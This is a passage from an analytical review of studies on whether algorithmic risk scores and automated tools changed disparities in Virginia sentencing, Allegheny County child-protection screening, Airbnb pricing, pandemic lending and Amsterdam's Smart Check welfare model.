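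Judges who disagreed with this recommendation had little reason to follow it. They had to explain in writing any departure from the guidelines, but the tool only added a more lenient option to the sentences the guidelines already allowed, so a judge could ignore the recommendation and impose the usual jail term without giving a reason.

The published study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concluded that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool but systematically departed from its recommendations. The study found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. "Judges" is partly shorthand, because prosecutors influenced many of the sentences through guilty pleas, which produced nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia.

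In the 2019 draft, people who scored just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation for an alternative punishment in only 44% of cases. They also became harsher towards people with high scores, although the tool never recommended this, and this cancelled out the leniency towards people with low scores. The published study covers 64,675 people convicted in the two years before and the two years after adoption. Its *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) estimates that adoption raised the incarceration rate by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

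Sending higher-risk people to prison in place of lower-risk people should have reduced crime. The share of people convicted of another felony within three years rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, but this change was also statistically indistinguishable from zero. One reason may be that the score did not predict reoffending very well. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked the reoffender as riskier 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built with additional data reached only 59%. Prediction was especially hard because everyone scored had committed a fairly similar, low-level offence.

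Judges were also pursuing aims other than preventing crime. The appendix compares people with the same risk score and recommended sentence, and accounts for differences between judges. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants, and women received sentences about 12% shorter than men. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less responsible. Youth is also one of the best predictors of reoffending, so a judge who is reluctant to jail young people will often depart from a risk score on purpose. In Virginia, the risk score only partly displaced the other aims of punishment, although Selbst and colleagues worried that a number for dangerousness would displace them.

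### Effects on race and age

Black defendants in the same comparison received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. This is a disparity in how judges used their discretion after the tool arrived, but it does not show that the tool made sentencing less fair, because Virginia's judges already sentenced black defendants more harshly before they had it.

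The change in the gap was too small to detect. Black defendants' sentences rose by an estimated 4% relative to white defendants' sentences. The plausible range runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 13%, so a moderate increase in the gap is possible.

The statewide average may also hide differences between courts. The 2019 draft identified the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cutoff. In their courts, black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants', and their sentences rose by about 17%. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges more often made exceptions for white defendants with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac called the result a red flag but were reluctant to generalise from it, since judges who respond strongly to a score may be unusual in other ways. The rise in incarceration is also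 only marginally significant.

The effect on young people is clearer. After adoption, defendants under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older defendants, and their sentences became about 12% longer. The incarceration estimate stays between 4 and 5 points whether the comparison covers two, six or eight years. Judges were still more lenient towards young people, but less so than before.

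The draft and the published version agree on most of this, but not on reoffending. The draft reported a statistically significant increase of about one percentage point, while the corresponding estimate in the later appendix is not significant. The published conclusion of "no detectable gains" is therefore safer than a claim that the tool increased crime. The draft's abstract also mentions the growing racial disparity in the most responsive courts, whereas the published abstract omits race and gives more weight to what would have happened if judges had followed the tool.

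In the draft, Stevenson and Doleac also examined a separate tool for sex offenders, which could only raise the recommended maximum sentence. Among people convicted of rape, the incarceration rate fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter, the opposite of what a designer would have predicted from the recommendations alone. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, which resembles Albright's explanation for the effect of bail recommendations.

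Judges used the nonviolent risk assessment less over time. In the early years they gave an alternative punishment to 45–50% of the people it rated low risk, and later to 35–40%. Estimates from the first two years may therefore overstate its influence in later years.

### What if judges had obeyed?

Stevenson and Doleac simulated the sentences people would have received if judges had always followed the tool. The results depend on whether following it means releasing low-risk people whom the guidelines would send to prison or giving them a shorter term in jail. The table gives estimated changes in the incarceration rate, in percentage points.

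| | All eligible defendants | Black relative to white | Under 23 relative to older |
|---|---|---|---|
| What judges actually did | No detectable change | No detectable change | +4 |
| No low-risk person goes to jail or prison | −19 | +3 | +12 |
| Low-risk people facing prison get 12 months in jail, and other low-risk people go free | −7 | No detectable change | +8 |

Releasing every low-risk person would reduce incarceration the most, but it would also widen the racial gap the most. The estimated widening of 3 percentage points is only marginally significant, but the same policy would also lengthen black defendants' sentences by 18% relative to white defendants', which is clearly significant. According to the 2019 draft, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than black defendants with the same recommended sentence. The more leniently a policy treats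 low-risk people, the more white defendants as a group therefore gain relative to black defendants.

The figures imply that incarceration would still fall for both groups, by roughly 18 percentage points for black defendants and 21 for white defendants. Someone who judged the policy only by the gap between the groups would reject it, but someone who wanted fewer black people in prison would probably support it. The simulation cannot show how the policy would affect public safety, because nobody knows which of the people who went to prison would have committed crimes if they had stayed free.

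### Allegheny County's hotline

Some child-protection agencies have abandoned risk tools over the same worries about race. Oregon stopped using one after concerns that it could disproportionately affect black families, and California dropped plans for another. The best-studied tool is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps hotline workers decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced it in August 2016.

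State law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the legal definition of abuse. Workers decide whether to investigate the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect, and they investigate about 44% of those. The tool uses county records, including past contact with child protection, the courts and the jail, to produce a score from 1 to 20. If the score is above 17 and there is a child aged 16 or under, the screen shows a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. The county then investigates by default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case. The investigators who later visit the family never see the score.

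A software fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so workers saw incorrect scores for some families. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They still tended to investigate when the score understated the risk. But they were slightly too willing to accept a wrong score when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

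The studies appear to contradict each other on race. Fogliato and colleagues concluded that introducing the tool did not significantly change disparities, and that workers did not override it more for one group than for another. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that disparities fell. Their data cover 93,650 reports from January 2010 to September 2019. About half involved a black child, although 13.5% of the county's population is black.

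| Gap between reports about black and white children | Before the tool | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Investigated, among reports with the same risk score and similar circumstances | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Investigated, among reports with scores of 18–20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |
| Child removed from home within three months | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

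Some of the original gap could have been justified if black children in these reports were in greater danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also estimated the gap between black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, measured by whether a child who stayed at home would enter foster care within six months. Nobody can observe this outcome for children the county removed, so the method gives a range instead of a single number. The gap was about 9 to 10 points before the tool and 6 to 7 points afterwards, so by this measure most of the unjustified disparity remained.

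The racial gap also varied much less from one worker to the next once they had the tool's score. This comparison covers the 29 workers who handled at least 20 reports both before and after the tool was introduced. In Kentucky, by contrast, differences in how judges responded to a tool widened the overall gap. Allegheny's hotline workers share one central office and need permission to override the strongest recommendation, whereas judges in different counties can act independently.

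### Why the Allegheny studies disagree

Part of the apparent conflict comes from different baselines. Fogliato and colleagues also reported that workers who used the tool produced much smaller disparities than the algorithm would have produced alone. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues made a similar comparison in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide by itself. They instead compare decisions made with the tool to those workers made before they had it. Workers using the tool could have produced smaller disparities than either the algorithm alone or workers without it, as seems to have happened in the Colorado trial run by Grimon and Mills. The comparison with the algorithm alone is relevant to whether to remove human discretion,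 while the comparison with past practice is relevant to whether to adopt the tool.

Different baselines cannot fully explain the studies' different results, because Fogliato and colleagues also compared decisions with past practice and found no significant change. A more likely explanation is that the two teams adjusted for different things or had different amounts of data. A result that is not significant in one analysis is compatible with a modest fall in another. The study periods are a less likely explanation. Fogliato and colleagues studied the original version of the tool, which the county updated in November 2018, while the later study also includes ten months of newer versions. But in the later study, the overall gap in investigations fell sharply in the year the county introduced the tool and then partly rebounded, so a study of the early years should have found a larger reduction.

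For investigations, Rittenhouse and colleagues had no comparison group that was unaffected by the tool. They compared the trend for black children with the trend for white children. If the county had made some other effort to treat families equally in 2016, this method could not have separated its effect from the tool's. The researchers knew of no such effort, and trends before 2016 do not suggest one. The gap also shrank most among the highest scores, where the default applied, whereas a general change in attitudes would probably have affected every score.

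For removals, they could use abuse reports as an unaffected comparison group, because the county investigated every one both before and after it adopted the tool. They subtracted the change in the racial gap in removals among abuse reports from the change among neglect reports. This design is stronger, but it uses only data from 2015 onwards, and the result is significant only at the 10% level. A simpler comparison without the abuse reports gives almost the same estimate, a fall of 1.9 points, with much greater precision.

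An earlier evaluation adds little evidence about disparities. The county hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince to assess the original tool independently. Their 2019 report, which covered 17 months of the tool's use, suggested that workers chose more accurately which cases to investigate, especially for white children, but the analysis had limited power to detect effects of any kind.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who co-wrote the 2026 study, built the tool under contract to the county and still work with the county on other projects. They also disclose interests in a data-analytics consultancy. In a 2024 draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues stated that nobody had commissioned the analysis, and the draft's main estimates match the published ones. The ties to the county and the consultancy are a reason to want a replication by people with no stake in the tool. Other researchers can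 apply to the county for the data, which the authors cannot publish. Chouldechova, a co-author of the study that found no change, had earlier co-written a paper with Vaithianathan about the tool's development, so the disagreement is not simply between insiders and outsiders.

The studies give stronger evidence that disparity fell among the highest-risk reports than that it fell lastingly across all reports. Among the highest-risk reports, the reduction appears to have persisted. The effect may have been concentrated in that group because workers had a default at the top of the scale. That would fit the results in Colorado, where workers had no default and the gap shrank among low scorers instead.

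### When more white families are investigated

Critics can object that a tool may close a racial gap by subjecting more white families to investigation, without sparing any black family.

In Allegheny, by contrast, most of the overall gap closed because workers investigated a smaller share of the reports about black children. Before any statistical adjustment, the estimates from Rittenhouse and colleagues imply that the investigation rate fell by about 4 percentage points for reports about black children and by less than 1 point for reports about white children.

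The objection fits the highest-risk reports better. At scores of 18–20, the tool increased investigations and the racial gap shrank by 6 points, so the investigation rate must have risen more for white children than for black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues similarly conclude that the tool disproportionately brought in white children at high risk of removal.

Whether this counts as an improvement depends on what the extra investigations find. Suppose two counties each narrow the racial gap in investigations by investigating 30 more white families. In one county, investigators find 20 children in serious danger whom the old process would have missed. In the other, they find one. The disparity shrinks by the same amount in both counties, and Black families are no better off in either. But the first county has protected white children who needed it, while the second has mostly subjected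 families to intrusive visits they didn't need.

Some evidence suggests that agencies were overlooking white children. Several studies that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite found that doctors were more likely to report possible abuse when a child was black, and more likely to miss it when a child was white. The Allegheny data also allow a rough test. The table shows mistakes as a share of the neglect reports about each group, using two definitions of an unnecessary investigation.

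| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, but child removed within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, but no child removed within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, but no allegation substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every kind of mistake became less common for both groups, so on this evidence the change in who was investigated was an improvement. The figures in the second and third rows fell for white children, whereas they would have risen if the county had closed the gap merely by adding pointless investigations of white families. The number of white children whom the county missed also fell by about a fifth, which suggests that many of the additional investigations reached children who needed them.

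Removal is an imperfect sign that a child was in danger because it is the agency's own decision, and an investigation can help a family without leading to a removal. Missed cases have no comparison group because the county investigates all abuse reports. Abuse reports do provide a comparison group for unnecessary investigations, and this comparison strengthens the result, because investigations that led to no removal or substantiated nothing became more common among abuse reports over the same period.

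Among the highest-risk reports, those with scores of 18–20, investigations that did not end in a removal became more common for both black and white children, which the averages obscure. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that these families may have received services that made removal unnecessary, in which case the extra investigations did some good. Otherwise, the county accepted more fruitless investigations of high-risk families in exchange for missing fewer children in danger. Investigations of high-risk families that substantiated no allegations became less common, which favours the first explanation.

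The same table is less encouraging about the gap between the groups. The share of children the county missed was 1.5 percentage points higher for black children than for white children, both before and after the tool was introduced. The gap in investigations that did not lead to a removal barely changed, from 5.8 points to 5.6, and the gap in unsubstantiated investigations narrowed from 3.1 points to 2.4. A study that measured disparity by these mistakes would report a much smaller change than one that measured it by the investigation rate, even with the same data and baseline.

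Black families still experienced more of both kinds of mistake. Workers investigated more of these families without finding grounds for removal, and left more of their children in homes the county later removed them from.

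## Before-and-after studies in lending and online markets

In many markets, people and firms choose whether to use a tool, unlike defendants and families reported to a hotline, who have no say in whether an agency uses a risk score. When use is voluntary, a tool's effect on a disparity depends both on how much it helps the users in each group and on *take-up*, the share of eligible people who use it.

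Suppose people in group A earn 100 a day on average and people in group B earn 90. A new tool raises each user's daily earnings by 5 in group A and by 10 in group B, but 60% of group A use it and only 20% of group B do. For simplicity, assume that users and non-users within each group earned the same before the tool was introduced.

| Average earnings | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
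| Before the tool | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Users, with the tool | 105 | 100 | 5 |
| Everyone, with the tool | 103 | 92 | 11 |

The gap halves among users but grows across everyone, because the average gain is 3 in group A (60% of 5) and only 2 in group B (20% of 10). Both groups still earn more than before. If take-up in group B rose to 30%, the gap would return to 10, and at 60% it would fall to 7. With t for take-up and g for the gain per user,

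change in gap = (t × g in group A) − (t × g in group B).

Data on usage alone therefore cannot show how a tool affects a disparity. Suppose 50% of the men in a company use a generative AI model and 40% of the women do. If the model adds 10 points to every user's output, men gain 1 point more than women on average. If it adds 10 points for male users and 15 for female users, women gain 1 point more than men on average, even though usage is the same.

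### Airbnb's pricing tool

In November 2015 the home-rental company Airbnb introduced Smart Pricing, a free tool that sets a listing's nightly price automatically. An Airbnb manager told Tech Brew (2021) that the company built it partly to address the difference in earnings between white and black hosts.

Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021) studied this question in *Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, using a random sample of Airbnb listings in seven American cities. They had usable data on 9,396 listings from July 2015 to August 2017. Airbnb does not publish hosts' race, so the researchers inferred it from profile photos with image-recognition software that was 92.5% accurate in tests. Before the tool arrived, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than black hosts with similar properties in similar neighbourhoods, a large gap given that the average listing earned about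 $71 a day. The two groups charged similar prices, but black hosts' occupancy rate was about 10 percentage points lower.

Hosts chose whether and when to switch the tool on, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Adopters' revenue was already rising relative to other hosts' before they switched it on. The researchers therefore reweighted the sample so that adopters and non-adopters matched on 44 characteristics, including location, amenities and number of bedrooms. In the reweighted sample, the two groups' revenues followed similar trends before adoption, so the researchers could estimate the effect with a difference-in-differences comparison.

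The tool raised revenue by $13.92 a day for black hosts and $5.22 for white hosts, according to a summary from the Rotman School of Management, where Mehta teaches. The $8.70 difference is enough to close 71% of the original gap, leaving $3.46 a day.

The software did not take race into account and cut prices by similar amounts for both groups. But in the busier months, the cuts raised occupancy by about 14 percentage points for black hosts and 6 points for white hosts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that demand for black hosts' properties is more sensitive to price. They found no significant evidence that the tool cut black hosts' prices more at times of year when guests respond most to price.

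The evidence that the tool raised revenue is stronger than the evidence that it helped black hosts more. Only 150 black hosts in the sample adopted the tool. When the researchers instead matched each user with similar non-users, which left 97 black adopters, the extra benefit to black hosts fell to $4.90 and was not statistically significant. A third method gave $7.58, which was significant. They also calculated that an unmeasured factor could eliminate the racial difference if it shifted the probability of adoption by 3.4 percentage points, while eliminating the average effect would take a shift of 8.3 points.

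### Did the tool widen the overall gap?

Black hosts were 41% less likely than white hosts to adopt Smart Pricing. Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the authors work, reports that the overall revenue gap between black and white hosts grew after the tool was introduced because far fewer black hosts used it. Tech Brew put the increase at 20%.

But the published gains and take-up rates do not produce that result. In the sample, hosts used the tool at some point for about 24% of white-owned listings and 15% of black-owned ones. Multiplying these shares by the gains per user gives an average benefit of about $1.30 a day for white hosts and $2 for black hosts, so the overall gap should have narrowed slightly. With these gains, it would have widened only if take-up among black hosts had been less than 38% of take-up among white hosts, and the actual figure was about 60%.

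Something else must account for the rest of the change. Black hosts who adopted the tool may have switched it off much sooner than white hosts did, or white hosts' revenue may have grown for unrelated reasons over the two years. The tool may also have harmed hosts who did not use it, if its lower prices drew away their guests. This could have affected a larger share of black-owned listings, about 85% of which never used the tool, compared with 76% of white-owned ones. One estimate in the study's appendix is weak evidence of such an effect in the low season, but most of the related estimates are not significant.

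Low take-up limited the good the tool did. If black hosts had adopted it as often as white hosts, then by the same calculation it would have narrowed the overall gap by about $2.10 a day instead of about 75 cents. The evidence that the tool itself widened the gap is much weaker.

### Why hosts might decline a useful tool

The reason for the difference in take-up is unclear, as an earlier Tech Brew (2021) article noted. On an online forum, hosts who rejected Smart Pricing said they did not trust the algorithm or Airbnb's motives, or that the suggested prices were too low. Zhang and colleagues used these comments to decide which characteristics to adjust for, but the comments do not explain why black hosts were less likely to adopt the tool.

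Some hosts may have been right to refuse Airbnb's pricing algorithm. Huang, in *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies*, finds that it is designed to maximise revenue and does not account for the value of hosts' time. A 14-percentage-point increase in occupancy adds about four nights of guests to a 30-day month, along with the extra cleaning and messages. Zhang and colleagues measured revenue, not profit or hours worked, so they may overstate how much better off the hosts who used the algorithm were. Huang proposes that the platform set how prices vary over time while hosts choose the overall price level.

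Encouraging more black hosts to adopt the tool would not help all of them equally. When the researchers divided neighbourhoods into four groups by education, black hosts gained significantly more than white hosts only in the second most educated group, where the extra benefit was about $15 a day, compared with 13 cents in the least educated group. Black hosts were least likely to adopt the tool in the most educated neighbourhoods, but it had no clear effect on revenue there, so the researchers advise Airbnb to start with the second most educated group.

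Airbnb told Tech Brew that the number of active American listings using the tool had grown by more than 50% in three years. That growth does not show whether the racial gap in take-up had closed. If use grew by half among both black and white hosts, black hosts would still be 41% less likely to use the tool.

Airbnb could also change the algorithm. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Algorithm Meant to Eliminate Racial Disparities in Airbnb Revenue* (2021), a press release from the study's publisher, says that taking racial factors into account would make prices and revenue more equal. Because American law forbids using race directly, the researchers suggest using characteristics that correlate with it, such as local education levels. They warn that this could still be unlawful if it affected racial groups differently, and that these characteristics predict a host's race only moderately well.

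Demand for black hosts' rooms is more sensitive to price, so a tool that accounted for this would probably recommend that black hosts charge less than white hosts for a similar room. This might equalise revenue, but black hosts would have to accommodate more guests to earn the same amount. Whether that is fairer depends on whether the goal is equal revenue or equal pay for the same service.

### Automated processing of pandemic loans

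When an institution adopts a tool for everyone it serves, individuals do not have to opt in. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines such a case in the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which the United States created in March 2020 to help small businesses survive the pandemic. Private lenders issued the loans and chose which firms to serve.

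The program removed most of the usual financial reasons for treating applicants differently. The government guaranteed every loan in full, and a fixed formula set each loan at 2.5 times the firm's monthly payroll. But some lenders received hundreds of times their normal volume of applications, so they had to decide whom to serve first.

Black-owned firms received 3.3% of the loans made by small banks, 6.2% of those made by the four largest banks and 26.5% of those made by *fintech* lenders, which are technology companies with highly automated processes. Fintech lenders made 17.4% of all loans in the study but 53.6% of those to black-owned firms. This comparison does not isolate the effect of automation, because fintech lenders also differed from banks in their customers and in where they did business.

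Howell and colleagues therefore compared 20 small and medium-sized banks that automated their processing during the program with 3,941 similar banks that did not. Software from an outside company took over tasks such as checking documents, screening for fraud and deciding whether a firm was eligible. In most cases automation did not change the website that applicants saw, so a sudden change in who applied is unlikely to explain the results.

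Before automation, 4.4% of these banks' loans went to black-owned firms. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points relative to the other banks. The two groups of banks had followed similar trends beforehand, although the data cover only about three months before each bank automated. The researchers had to predict owners' race from names and locations, but they found similar results among owners who reported their race.

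Part of the increase came from lower costs. Lenders earned a 5% fee on most loans. The median loan was $14,886 for a black-owned firm and $23,700 for a white-owned one, so a 5% fee would be about $740 and $1,190. If staff spend the same time on each application, a bank has a reason to process the larger loan first, even if nobody there is prejudiced. Automation makes small loans cheaper to process, and online lending can reach firms in areas with few bank branches. After adjusting for loan size, location and other characteristics of the firms, Howell and colleagues still found an increase of 4.3 points.

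Automation had a larger effect in places with more hostility towards black people. The study measured this hostility in six ways, including racist Google searches, tests of implicit bias and housing segregation. The pattern suggests that automation helped partly by taking decisions away from prejudiced staff. The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed the staff making decisions, but the researchers checked that other local characteristics did not explain the pattern.

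### Did more firms get a loan?

A bank could lend to more black-owned firms by attracting them from other lenders, which would leave the total number of black-owned firms with loans unchanged. To address this, Howell and colleagues used about 280,000 applications from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent each application nearly at random to a bank or a fintech lender, without letting applicants choose.

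At fintech lenders, black-owned firms were as likely as similar firms to get a PPP loan. At conventional lenders, they were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get one from that lender and 5.8 points more likely to get no PPP loan at all. The kind of lender therefore affected whether some firms got any help. Fintech lenders differ from banks in more than automation, so this comparison supports the finding about automation but doesn't prove it on its own.

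The number of loans also doesn't measure how long firms waited. The first round of funding ran out on 16 April 2020, less than two weeks after lending began, and many fintech lenders joined only after several weeks. A firm that depended on them might have received its money too late to keep its staff. As in the models of partial compliance, one group came to rely heavily on the minority of institutions that treated it better.

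One of the study's authors worked for Ocrolus, a company that analyses documents for lenders and supplied some of the data, and another was an unpaid contractor there. The main comparison of banks is easier for other researchers to check because it used public loan records and took its automation dates from a different company and news reports.

### Lending with credit risk

These results may not carry over to ordinary loans, where a lender loses money if the borrower defaults. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential data on American mortgage applications, including the recommendations of automated systems that did not consider race. These systems approved minority applicants less often because those applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to their assets.

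Human decisions left less room for improvement in mortgage lending than in the PPP. Observable differences in risk explained most of the racial gap in mortgage denials. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and Bhutta and colleagues attribute at least part of it to risks that lenders could see but the researchers could not. Automating the final decision could remove any part of that remaining gap that came from human bias, but it would leave the larger gap that comes from differences in credit scores and debt.

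## Audits of live systems in welfare, hiring, health and education

Auditors of live systems rarely have a good baseline. Amsterdam's welfare office is an exception, because the city measured the mistakes of both its caseworkers and its model, then let journalists check the figures.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to find errors in a larger share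 of the applications it did investigate.

Amsterdam had reason to be careful after a national scandal in which Dutch officials, partly because of an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. Most of those parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The city chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see what raised a score. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

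The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the designers to drop several variables, but it still wanted the project stopped. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The designers first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the false positive share, meaning wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group. An office can calculate this share by checking only the flagged applications. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also have to find out how many of the unflagged applicants had clean files.

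By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Reweighting the training data

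The city tried to remove the bias by *reweighting*, which makes some past cases count for more than others when the model learns. A standard formula, described by Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, compares the number of cases of each kind with the number there would be if group and outcome were unrelated:

weight = expected number of cases / actual number of cases.

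Suppose the training data contain 600 Western and 400 non-Western applicants, and half of all the files warranted investigation.

| Past cases | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation warranted | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
| Western, not warranted | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |
| Non-Western, investigation warranted | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not warranted | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |

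After weighting, half of each group's files seem to warrant investigation, so the model is less likely to associate signs of a non-Western background with risk. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions. In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants.

The city had not tried to correct any other disparity. The model still wrongly flagged men more often, and the disadvantage for full-time parents grew. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also widened substantially. But the city's internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and officials decided to try it on real applicants.

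In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, the city wrote that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry now lists the tool as out of use. The city last updated the entry in September 2025, but it kept the claim about equal treatment and added nothing about the pilot's results.

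### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check, and the pattern reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also led to more investigations, but the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to warrant one than those caseworkers used to pick. More people therefore probably went through a groundless investigation, a harm that comparisons between groups do not measure.

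Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, but from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to the autumn of 2024.

The sources also conflict on whether the pilot had a human baseline. According to the methodology, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two. The article republished by the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications at the same time as the model. These accounts could both be partly right, because the register entry describes an employee who checked each flagged application before a full investigation began. That check shows whether a flag was justified, but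 finding out whom a caseworker would have picked without the model would have required somebody to screen every application without seeing the flags.

### Why the bias might have reversed

Reweighting alone cannot easily explain the reversal. After the city adjusted the weights for nationality, the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women in the city's tests. Something else must have differed between the tests and the pilot, at least for gender.

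One possible explanation is the mix of applicants. Suppose a model flags 20% of Dutch and 20% of non-Dutch applicants, and half the flags in each group are wrong. The false positive share is then 10% in both groups. If the next year's Dutch applicants make fewer errors on their forms but the model still flags 20% of them, 60% of those flags might be wrong. Their false positive share would then rise to 12%, even though the model had not changed. The training data differed even more from the pilot population, because they covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate.

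The labels may also have shifted. A flag counts as wrong only when city staff decide that the file did not warrant investigation, a judgement the city admitted was subjective. The groups that Smart Check wrongly flagged more often in the pilot were the same ones that caseworkers had wrongly picked out before. If staff found fewer faults in the files of women and Dutch nationals, any screening method could seem biased against those groups. The earlier tests gave the opposite result, which counts against this explanation. However, the reviewers in those tests knew that their decisions would not affect anyone, and staff may have judged differently when the decisions did. The city could have checked by having two people label the same files independently, with names and nationalities hidden.

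Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. More than half the training cases warranted investigation, so the model predicted problems far more often than they occur among real applicants. This convincingly explains the extra investigations, which a higher threshold would have reduced. It explains the reversed bias less convincingly, because a higher threshold would remove some wrong flags from every group but could remove more from one group than another, and so either narrow or widen the gap.

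Chance is also hard to rule out. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A risk 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated men and women identically. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the numbers would be 195 and 160, and chance would produce such a difference only about one time in 30. The city also compared people by other characteristics, such as nationality, and the journalists added parenthood. Each additional comparison made it more likely that at least one gap would appear by chance.

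A change in the mix of applicants could explain both reversals, and a low threshold could explain the rise in investigations, but the pilot was too small and too short to confirm either explanation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. He said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. Groot Wassink thought it would be very hard to justify a tool that had shown such bias.

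### Back to the caseworkers

The Smart Check pilot is good evidence that a model can pass a fairness test and then fail the same test in use, but much weaker evidence on whether Smart Check made welfare screening less fair. The model's bias in the pilot was in the same direction as the caseworkers' earlier bias, and nobody can say which was larger because the two were not compared at the same time.

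Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", which has biases of its own. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs, paperwork and its distrust of claimants. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A wrong flag from such an algorithm would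 have done little harm.

De Zwart had also warned that balancing errors by nationality could leave migrant women worse off without anyone noticing. The journalists could not check this in their audit because they received totals for only one characteristic at a time. European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent it code to run. They had to trust the city's figures, though they found no sign of tampering. The city could not reproduce its split of the data into training and test cases, and some of its results for the reweighted model differed by more than rounding error from those in its published bias report.

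### When health records undercount illness

A model can balance its errors against the recorded labels and still be unfair if those labels are wrong. The best-known example is the American health algorithm that Mullainathan examined in 2019 with Ziad Obermeyer and others. It predicted costs, so its scores reflected black patients' unequal access to care.

Whether reweighting helps in such a case depends on why the groups' records differ. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of depression after childbirth. If a minority group truly has more cases and doctors record them all, reweighting will lower the group's predicted risk, and the model will miss more of its cases. If doctors screen the group less often and record too few cases, reweighting will raise its predicted risk and may partly correct the error. The formula uses only the recorded numbers, so it adjusts a group with few recorded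 cases the same way whether the group is healthier or doctors missed cases.

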